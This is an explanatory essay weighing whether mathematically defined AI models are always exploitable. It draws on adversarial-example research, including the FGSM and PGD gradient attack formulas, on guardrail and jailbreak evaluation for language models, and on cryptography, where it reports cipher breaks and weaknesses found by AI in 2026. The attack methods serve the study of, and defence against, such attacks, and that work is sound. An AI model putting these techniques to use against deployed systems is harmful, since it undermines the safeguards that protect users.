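# "If math can make something, math can break it": are mathematically defined models always exploitable?

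## What the argument claims and how to test it

"If math can make something, math can break it" is an informal saying about the security of artificial intelligence, not a theorem. The idea is that because an AI model is entirely mathematical, there must also be a mathematical way to make it fail. The saying can be interpreted in several ways, some much easier to defend than others.

The premise that models are mathematically defined is correct. A model is a function, a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes a neural network as F(x) = y, where x and y are lists of numbers. In a photograph classifier, x holds the pixel values and y holds one score for each possible label. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add to 1, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. A language model is also a function of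 this kind once software has converted the words into numbers. Anyone who has the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, can compute its output for any input.

The argument usually continues as follows. The model has exact properties, and mathematics is how people discover exact properties. A model that must handle an enormous range of inputs will get some of them wrong. The same equations determine its right and wrong answers, so an attacker with enough skill and computing power can work out which inputs produce wrong ones.

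Zealynx's *Linear Algebra & Calculus Attack Vectors in Large Language Models*, a tutorial from a security auditing firm, argues in this spirit. It lists attacks under linear algebra, calculus, probability theory and statistics. Under linear algebra, for example, it lists crafted inputs, poisoned training data and the extraction of private data. It does not show that these attacks must work on every model. Cox (2026), in *NIST Published The Mathematical Proof Of My AI Security Work*, makes a much stronger claim: "You cannot mathematically secure AI systems. Not ever." Cox sells training in AI security, and the newsletter bases its claim on a proof from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's summary describes a narrower result, that a fixed set of guardrails, meaning rules or filters that should stop a model from serving forbidden requests, is not universally robust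 against prompts that adapt to it. This does not rule out securing a system in some other way.

Edgar Allan Poe made a similar claim about secret codes in *A Few Words on Secret Writing* (1841): "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". A month later, he added that he did not propose to solve all ciphers himself. This was a sensible qualification, because a solution can exist without any particular person being able to find it.

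### Adversarial examples, budgets and threat models

The best-studied way to make a model fail is the adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) described small worst-case changes that make a network give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but gives a different label to a second picture that looks identical to people.

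The perturbation budget, usually written ε, defines "slightly" as a number, the largest change the attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts x′ as an adversarial example for x if the distance between them is at most ε and the model misclassifies x′. The distance is normally measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, while the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same alteration can have very different sizes under the two norms, so a budget means little unless the reader knows which norm it uses. For example, an image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If every number shifts by 0.031, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7.

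A budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attacker may want any error, or a particular one, such as having a malicious program classified as harmless. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send the model inputs and see its outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker knows how the defence works. Defenders may keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, but it must be easy to replace and the attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system.

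Assuming that attackers can make only small changes to an input simplifies the mathematics, but real attackers often don't face that limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automated copyright detector. The streamer can crop the picture heavily or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues therefore prefer a wider definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a normal one.

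### Three claims in one slogan

With these terms in place, the slogan splits into three claims.

- The existence claim: for every useful model, some input makes it fail.
- The search claim: an attacker can find such an input at a cost worth paying.
- The no-defence claim: no change to the model or system removes such inputs while keeping it useful.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. The search claim implies the existence claim, because an input must exist to be found. The no-defence claim implies the search claim if "such inputs" means inputs an attacker has the resources to find, because leaving the model unchanged counts as one of the possible changes.

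The reverse implications do not hold. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) built a classification task in which adversarial examples exist but an attacker with realistic computing power cannot find them. They start from any classifier with a known weakness and attach a digital signature to every input, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The new classifier refuses to label any input whose signature fails the check. An attacker who alters an input must therefore forge a signature for the altered version, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The adversarial examples still exist, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked.

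In the full construction, each input includes the key for checking signatures, encoded with an error-correcting code so that replacing the key would take a larger change than the budget permits. The task is artificial, since ordinary photographs don't have signatures, and Garg and colleagues left open whether image classification could get similar protection. But even one example shows that the search claim needs its own evidence.

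A simpler example shows how the search claim differs from the no-defence claim. Suppose a rule classifies a number as positive or negative, and people only ever use it on numbers at least 1 away from zero. A careless programmer puts the dividing line at 0.9 instead of 0. The rule makes no mistakes in normal use, but an attacker who can change the number by 0.2 can turn 1 into 0.8 and get the answer "negative". This attack is easy to find and easy to fix by moving the line to 0.

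The claim that no defence works could mean that every defence falls to some attack or, more strongly, that one attack beats every defence. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied when the weaker claim leads to the stronger. They proved that for any classification task that is learnable within certain resource limits, there is at least one of a single attack that fools every defender whose computing resources are below roughly the square root of the attacker's, or a single defence that withstands every attacker whose resources are below roughly the square root of the defender's. In their setting, a defence may also flag suspicious inputs, and an attack has to avoid standing out. Which of the two exists depends on the task, so knowing that the defender's model is a function is not enough to tell.

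The same work shows why the no-defence claim has to specify the system as well as the model. On some specially built tasks with many valid answers, and under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing each input can resist attack, while every fixed, published model with the same training budget fails. Attacking only the weights would not test that defence.

The three claims also need different tests. One bad input confirms the existence claim for one model. Refuting it means ruling out every input within the budget, and random testing is nearly useless for that. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Testing the search claim means running the best available attack, designed for the particular defence, and measuring how much effort it takes.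 If the attack fails, the model may be strong or the attack may be poor. Only a proof covering all possible defences can establish the no-defence claim, though a long run of broken defences is a reason to be pessimistic about the next one. A single working defence would refute the claim for that task and threat model.

### Why being mathematical is not enough

Does "mathematically defined" on its own imply any of the three? Two very small functions show that it does not.

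A constant function gives the same output whatever the input, so no attacker can change its answer. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every picture, which is perfectly robust and completely unreliable. The equivalent language model refuses every request and so never produces anything harmful. The existence claim therefore has to include the word "useful", because a constant function would otherwise be a counterexample.

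The other function is the repaired rule from above, which reports the sign of a single number and which people use only on numbers at least 1 away from zero. Any change smaller than 1 leaves the sign the same, so an attacker limited to such changes can't flip the answer, even with full knowledge of the rule and unlimited computing power. Unlike the constant function, this rule is useful. People could use one like it to tell whether a tank is filling or draining, provided the flow is never close to zero. The rule is mathematically defined, yet all three claims are false of it under this threat model.

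The same reasoning extends from single numbers to inputs such as photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks whichever class is nearer to the input. If an input from class A is moved by less than r, it is still less than r from class A. It must also be more than r from class B, because otherwise the original input would have been less than 2r from class B. The classifier therefore still picks class A, which is correct. The sign rule is the case r = 1.

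Real image collections have this kind of gap. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images with different labels in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the smallest distance between such training images was 0.212 in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with a usual attack budget of 0.031. In SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, it was 0.094 against the same budget, after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. Both distances are more than twice the budget, as the theorem requires.

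The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, not every photograph someone might take. The classifier in the proof also requires the distance from an image to the whole of each class, including pictures nobody has collected, and nobody has that for dogs or pandas. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the networks people train fall short of what the theorem allows, and that the reasons were poorly understood. Still, if trained image classifiers are fragile, it cannot be because they are functions, since the robust classifier in the theorem is a function too. The cause has to be in the data or in how people build and train the classifiers.

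### What counts as a break

This report has not yet defined "fail" or "break". Whether an attack breaks a function depends on which property people want the function to have. Suppose an attacker with a larger budget changes 1.5 to −1.5, so that the sign rule now reports "negative". If the rule was supposed to keep its answer steady, the attacker has broken it. But if the same rule was supposed to report the sign of whatever number it receives, it has done so correctly, and no input will ever break it.

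Whether an attack breaks a defence depends just as much on the threat model. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence whose designers promise resistance to changes of at most 1.5 in the ℓ2 norm. Fooling it with changes of less than 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm is worth publishing, but does not break the defence, because the designers never promised to stop such changes. Without a threat model, they write, proposed defences are often either impossible or trivial to falsify. An attacker without limits could alter the network's weights, or change a picture until it shows something else. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that unconstrained attackers can typically get past any defence, so tests against them work better as sanity checks than as realistic threat models. The slogan is close to true when attackers are unconstrained,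 but in that case it is of almost no use to a defender.

A "break" is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. According to *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers on image classifiers could agree to measure whether a small change to an image produced a wrong label. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, and researchers usually let the attacker type anything. Some attacks therefore count as successes but gain the attacker nothing, as when a model repeats a harmful passage that the user has just supplied. People apply the slogan most freely to language models, even though the meaning of "break" is least settled for them.

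Finally, the slogan is too broad if read literally, because almost anything can be described mathematically, including bridges, door locks and the orbit of the Moon. An engineer's equations for a bridge give the load that would bring it down, but they may also show that no lorry that fits on the road is heavy enough. An attacker also doesn't need a mathematical target. Gilmer and colleagues note that hand-written classification rules can be fooled, and that camouflage and disguises fool people.

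"Math can break it" also leaves out the attacker, who needs a method, a budget and a reason to attack. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the security writer Bruce Schneier repeats his older remark that "math has no agency". Encryption has to be written as code and run on a computer, and outside academic papers attackers mostly exploit the code or the computer rather than the mathematics. Successful attacks and successful defences can both be written down as mathematics afterwards. Some ciphers have been proven unbreakable with any amount of computing, and for some models and inputs there are proofs that no change to the input within a stated limit alters the answer.

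## Ciphers that mathematics has and has not broken

The one-time pad is the best-known cipher with a proof that no amount of computing can break it. It works on bits, the 0s and 1s in which computers store text. The sender and the receiver share a secret key, a random string of bits the same length as the message. To produce the encrypted message, or ciphertext, the sender compares each bit of the message with the key bit in the same position and writes 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers the message by comparing the ciphertext with the key in the same way.

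Suppose the message is 10 and the key is 01. The bits differ in both positions, so the ciphertext is 11. An eavesdropper who intercepts 11 and has unlimited computing power can try every key:

| Key | Message that this key would turn into 11 |
|---|---|
| 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 |
| 11 | 00 |

The search produces all four two-bit messages, a list the eavesdropper could have written down without intercepting anything.

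In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon made this argument exact. Suppose the eavesdropper already thinks there is a 70% chance that the message is 10. For any message, exactly one of the four equally likely keys turns it into 11, so the chance of seeing 11 is always 1/4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the message is 10, given the ciphertext 11, is 0.7 × 1/4 ÷ 1/4, which is still 0.7. The same cancellation happens for messages of any length. More computing power doesn't help the eavesdropper because the ciphertext holds no information about the message except its length.

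The proof requires the key to be random, as long as the message, kept secret by the two parties, and used only once. A sender who chose the key 00 half the time would send the message unencrypted half the time. If the sender made the key by repeating a single random bit, it could only be 00 or 11, and the ciphertext 11 would rule out the messages 10 and 01. Shannon showed that every cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. If the sender encrypts both 10 and 11 with the key 01, the ciphertexts are 11 and 10. These differ only in the second position, so an eavesdropper can tell without the key that the messages do too.

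The proof also covers only secrecy. An attacker who changes the ciphertext from 11 to 10 in transit makes the receiver read 11 instead of 10. But within its threat model, the one-time pad refutes both Poe's remark about ciphers and the existence claim. The eavesdropper knows every equation in the system but not the key, and those equations prove that the attack fails.

### Security that depends on the attacker's costs

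The one-time pad is rarely practical, because the two parties must exchange in advance a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. Most encryption therefore uses short keys and relies on computational security, which means that an attack exists but would take too much computation. AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, has a version with 2^128 possible keys. Someone who has a few messages and their encrypted forms could try each key until one fits, but at a billion billion keys per second, that would take about ten trillion years. The existence claim is therefore true of AES, but the search claim is false as far as anyone has publicly shown.

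Schneier points out in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that adding one bit to the key slightly increases the defender's work but doubles the attacker's.

Most of this kind of security depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute f(x) from x, but every fast program given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. It is only a candidate because nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, as Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains.

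Cryptographers work around this gap with proofs by reduction, which show that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that people have long tried and failed to solve. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has a short proof of this kind. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. Decrypting means finding a square root in this arithmetic, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

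Suppose an attacker has a machine that finds these square roots without the primes. The attacker could also use it to factor N. With N = 15, the attacker might pick 2, square it and give the machine 4. Four numbers below 15 have squares that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, namely 2, 7, 8 and 13. The machine receives only the 4, so its answer can't depend on which of them the attacker picked, and half the time the answer will be useful. If it is 7, subtracting 2 gives 5, a factor of 15. If it is 8, subtracting 2 gives 6, which shares the factor 3 with 15. If it is 2 or 13, the attacker tries again with another number. Breaking Rabin's scheme is therefore about as hard as factoring.

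The same calculation becomes an attack on the scheme if an attacker can persuade the holder of the secret primes to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choosing. The holder then does the machine's part of the calculation, and the attacker gets the factors. Practical versions of the scheme prevent this by adding structure to messages.

A reduction leaves the underlying assumption unproved, but it lets cryptographers study one function instead of every detail of every scheme. Quanta Magazine reports that Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass went further and proved that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard, in a specific sense, to compute a version of Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how far a string of numbers is from random.

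### What would follow if P = NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is an open question. Inverting a one-way function is an NP search problem, because checking a proposed input only requires computing the function once. If P = NP, a computer can solve every such problem in polynomial time, so one-way functions do not exist.

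If P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice, according to Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). The one-time pad would survive, since its security proof assumes nothing about computing power. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* illustrates how wide the gap between theory and practice could be with a factoring method that takes n^10 steps for an n-bit number. This is polynomial, but a 2,048-bit number would take about 1.3 × 10^33 steps, or 41 million years at a billion billion steps per second. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has long argued that someone might even prove P = NP without showing how to build a fast method.

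A proof that P and NP differ would not make today's ciphers safe. It would show that some NP problems have hard cases, whereas a cipher needs one particular problem to be hard for nearly every random key. In The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026), analysts at the brokerage K33 similarly note that faster algorithms aimed at Bitcoin's particular cryptography could still appear. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post written after a run of AI proofs in his field of complexity theory, Aaronson (2026) says he thinks a proof that P ≠ NP is not far off, but also that some newly discovered algorithms will break ciphers now in use.

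Assumptions about hardness can be wrong. Researchers had widely accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with a proof that OpenAI checked in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The new algorithm is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so it does not settle P versus NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* notes.

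### Schemes that mathematics did break

The Vigenère cipher resisted mathematicians for more than three centuries. Friedrich Kasiski, a German infantry officer, published a method for breaking it in 1863, but few people noticed, and in 1868 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, still called it unbreakable. A long record of failed attacks is evidence of a cipher's strength, but much weaker evidence than Shannon's proof.

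RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, let strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, which contains the product of two primes, and anyone who can factor that product can decrypt. In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast factoring method for quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary machines can. The method depends on finding the length of a repeating cycle. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the remainders repeat, so the cycle has length four. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. A large quantum computer could find the cycle length quickly even for a number hundreds of digits long, but nobody has yet built one large enough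 to break RSA this way.

Factoring on ordinary hardware has also advanced, though much more slowly. In September 2026 the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored RSA-896, a public challenge number, using the company's Claude model and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *Germany Investigates Whether RSA-2048 Has Been Cracked* (2026). Weis said this did not affect the far stronger 2,048-bit keys in common use. In November a Google system improved the best proven upper limit on how long factoring takes, which had stood since 1992. The advance was theoretical, because programmers already had a method that appears to run about that fast, as Exame's *IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática de 34 anos* (2026) explains.

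The threat from quantum computers led cryptographers to look for replacements, and some of those failed much more completely than RSA has. SIKE, a scheme built on isogenies, which are maps between curves, had reached the later stages of a NIST competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. The attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE's users had to publish some extra numbers so that both sides could arrive at the same key, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret from those numbers. Because the attack relied on this extra information, it did not require solving the general isogeny problem.

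AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) adds another example, McEliece, a scheme that had survived for nearly 50 years. In August 2026 researchers published an attack that, on preliminary estimates, reduced the computation needed to find a key to below NIST's security threshold. The article suggests that such failures may share a cause, because any mathematical structure orderly enough to let two strangers agree on a secret in public may also be orderly enough to let an eavesdropper work it out.

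This more careful version of the slogan could be true. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he named Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. Shared-key ciphers and digital signatures would still work there. Designers of shared-key ciphers can choose among a huge number of ways to scramble bits, and it would be surprising if every one had a shortcut for breaking it. Public-key schemes need much more structure, and cryptographers know only a few kinds of structure that work. But the breaking of some public-key schemes does not prove that all of them must break, and several kinds still have no known practical attack.

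### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, a month after Schneier wrote that AI was not advancing cryptography. One attack was on HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next set of digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Researchers had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure if they could find one efficiently, but they didn't know whether anyone could. The model found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

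The attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. This makes the search claim true for that key size. Larger versions remain impractical to attack because the work still grows exponentially with the size of the key. The no-defence claim is still not true, since doubling the key size would restore the original security, though it would also remove much of HAWK's appeal.

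The other attack was on a weakened form of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten, and it does not affect the full cipher. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, but it requires the encryptions of about 2^105 chosen messages, more than anyone could collect.

A third result caused more alarm. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The algorithm exploits extra algebraic structure in the lattices used by two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), as one measure of this structure grows, the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than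 cryptographers had believed possible. But the standards keep that measure fixed at 256 and gain strength in another way. Even against their smallest versions, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks need less computation.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys or algorithms in a hurry is riskier. CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, and recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics and building systems that make schemes easy to replace.

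On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced further findings. While testing unreleased models, each company independently discovered flaws in cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and were there from the start. According to the companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and restricted access to the details. They did not name the algorithms, publish their methods or state what resources an attack would require.

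The statement is good evidence that mathematical flaws in widely used schemes can go unnoticed for years. Because it doesn't give the resources an attack would need, it can't show whether the search claim is true of those schemes for any realistic attacker. It doesn't support the no-defence claim, since the companies recommend moving to standards that use different mathematics and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

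### What ciphers have that classifiers usually lack

One obstacle to giving a classifier the same kind of protection as a cipher is that a cipher relies on a secret key. An attacker may know everything else about the cipher, and if the key leaks, its owner can generate a new one in a fraction of a second. In the white-box setting, a classifier has no secret. Its owner can hide the weights, but they are much harder to replace than a key, and an attacker may still learn a lot by sending inputs and studying the outputs. The signature-checking classifier of Garg and colleagues does rely on a secret key, but only because its inputs arrive already signed.

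A cipher also has an exact specification, which states the property that a security proof establishes. Cryptographers often write it as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic resources can do noticeably better than chance. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the strongest attacks are simple to check. Anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Partial speedups such as the AES result are harder to check, and two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident in that one. They still had an agreed definition to check it against, whereas there is no comparable definition of a picture of a panda, and a harmful answer is even harder to define.

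The hardest feature of ciphers to copy may be the gap between the work of using one and the work of attacking it. Cipher designers know how to make the attacker's work grow exponentially while the user's hardly changes, and they can choose a function whose only purpose is scrambling. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by one bit gives output that looks as random as the output from any other wrong key, so a near miss doesn't help the attacker. A classifier, however, has to give similar answers for similar pictures to be useful. Nobody has found a setting that makes an ordinary image classifier twice as hard to fool but only slightly slower to run.

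### Failures around the mathematics

Strong mathematics does not guarantee a secure system. Before Claude found flaws in cryptographic algorithms, it had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptography libraries. These vulnerabilities came from programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms, and an attacker could have exploited them even if the algorithms were perfect.

Schneier expects machine learning to follow the same pattern. Researchers made a plastic turtle that an image classifier labeled a gun from every angle. An intruder who broke into the computer could get the same result by swapping the labels "turtle" and "gun", even if the classifier resisted every altered image. Someone who wants to copy a model can send it carefully chosen queries, but breaking into the machine that stores it may be easier.

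Schneier still thinks the mathematics matters, because an eavesdropper who can break a cipher can collect everyone's traffic and read it at leisure, whereas hacking into computers takes effort for each target. Strong encryption forces even an intelligence agency to choose its targets. Attacks on a model fall between codebreaking and hacking. They don't scale as well as codebreaking, but they are safer for the attacker than breaking in, because the attacker only has to use the system in the ordinary way. When the essay first appeared in 2020, Schneier expected the security of machine learning to mature as cryptography had after the 1990s. If Rando and colleagues' 2026 assessment is right, that has not yet happened for language models.

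### Bringing cryptography's method to AI

Cryptography matured largely because researchers began to define security exactly and prove reductions, instead of calling a scheme secure until someone broke it. Some security researchers now want to do the same for AI. Their proposal treats any AI system, whether a classifier, a chatbot or an agent that acts on a user's behalf, as a pair of algorithms, one that learns a model from data and one that uses the model to answer a query. The system is then tested in two games. The first tests whether it does its job when nobody interferes. The second gives an attacker specified powers, such as seeing the model, writing the prompt or tampering with the training data, and measures how often the attacker can make the system fail.

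Both games need a rule that decides whether an answer is acceptable. The proposal splits this rule into a test for helpfulness and a test for harmlessness, and an answer has to pass both. Different components can then handle the two tests, and a proof about the whole system can build on proofs about its parts, as proofs in cryptography do. In one such design, a creative model writes a program for an agent, and a second, more limited model has to prove that the program obeys a set of written rules before the agent runs it. This only works if the creative model writes code clear and well documented enough for the second model to analyse.

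Exact definitions can also show, before anyone builds a system, that two goals conflict. A model that must never reveal anything about its training data can't give useful answers that depend on that data. The proposal's remedy is to leave private material out of the training set or restrict who may use a model trained on it.

The main difficulty is defining the rule. In Rabin's scheme, a few lines of arithmetic can check whether the attacker has won, but no program can determine whether a reply was useful to the person who asked, or harmful in the setting where they will use it. The proposal acknowledges this and suggests that the theory of computation may need new tools for goals that people can recognise but not define. Until then, a proof in this style can show that a system satisfies its rule against a given attacker, but people will still have to judge whether the rule was the right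 one.

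## How a model's own equations guide an attacker

Developers train neural networks with gradients, and an attacker can use gradients to make the same networks fail. This is the best argument for the slogan because it includes a method of attack.

A training program gives an image classifier a labelled photograph and computes the loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low score. The program then uses backpropagation to calculate how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. It adjusts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process for many photographs.

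An attacker who has the weights keeps them fixed and changes the photograph. Backpropagation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The attacker moves each value in the direction that raises the loss. One run of backpropagation covers every pixel, so the attack takes little more computation than using the classifier.

### One step with the gradient

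Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, θ is the list of weights and J is the loss. The symbol ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" replaces each number in it with +1 or −1. So every pixel value moves by ε, the whole ℓ∞ budget, up if that raises the loss and down otherwise.

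The well-known panda picture was made with this method, using ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

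### Why many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. Suppose an image has 10,000 numbers, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive total means "panda". The attacker may change each number by 0.01.

If the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative weight, each change takes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the score. Together, the 10,000 changes take off 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the classifier no longer labels it a panda.

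Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each change. Each one still moves the score by 0.0001, but about half raise it and half lower it. The typical size of the total is 0.0001 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.01. The score stays close to 0.6, and the chance that random changes push it below zero is less than one in 10^780.

The two alterations are equally large in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and differ only in direction. A classifier can therefore handle grainy photographs and still fail under attack. Training on random noise doesn't help much. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the deeper MNIST network on two kinds of noise, FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

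In general, with n inputs and an average weight size of m, aligned changes move the score by εmn, while random ones typically move it by about εm√n. Aligned changes therefore move the score about √n times as far, which is 100 times in this example and about 55 times for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers.

This doesn't prove that every linear classifier is fragile. If all panda photographs scored at least 5, a change of 1.0 would never alter the label. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls high dimension a "potential cause" of adversarial examples. It shows that, for a linear classifier, an image has an adversarial example if it is further from the correct dividing line than from the classifier's, or if the two lines run in very different directions. Theorems about more general classifiers also need assumptions, for example about how the images are distributed.

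### Many steps with the gradient

Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image is only a reliable guide close to that image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and L is the loss. Π is the projection that brings the image back within the budget. For example, if a pixel started at 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, a step might take it to 0.54, and projection would bring it back to 0.53.

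Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied how reliable this search is. A network's loss has many peaks within the budget, so PGD could easily have stopped at a low one. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at many different altered versions, but with almost the same loss. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

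Gradient attacks hardly ever fail against ordinary classifiers. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that a standard network classifies 94.78% of unaltered photographs correctly and 0% under attack.

PGD can also be part of training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the developer's problem as

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where δ is any change within the budget and E is the average over labelled images. The inner part is the attacker's problem, and PGD gives an approximate solution. The outer part is ordinary training, except that the program uses the attacked images. This is adversarial training, and it makes the gradient much less useful to an attacker. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, one FGSM step cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. An adversarially trained network still got 89.3% right after 100 PGD steps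 from each of 20 starting points.

The result was weaker on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 0.031. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, networks that could learn to classify digits with normal training instead became constant functions, which are robust but useless because they give every image the same label.

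A network's accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) is only an upper limit on its robustness. Some defences have hidden the gradients that the attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples.

### Competing explanations of fragility

Gradients explain how an attacker finds a good direction, but researchers disagree about why such a short move in that direction is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the near-linearity of neural networks. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, so the arithmetic of the linear classifier roughly applies. The success of a one-step attack supports this explanation, as does a comparison with radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only to inputs near a particular point. One such network also got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those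 wrong answers was only 1.2%. However, these networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't train deeper versions that were both accurate and resistant.

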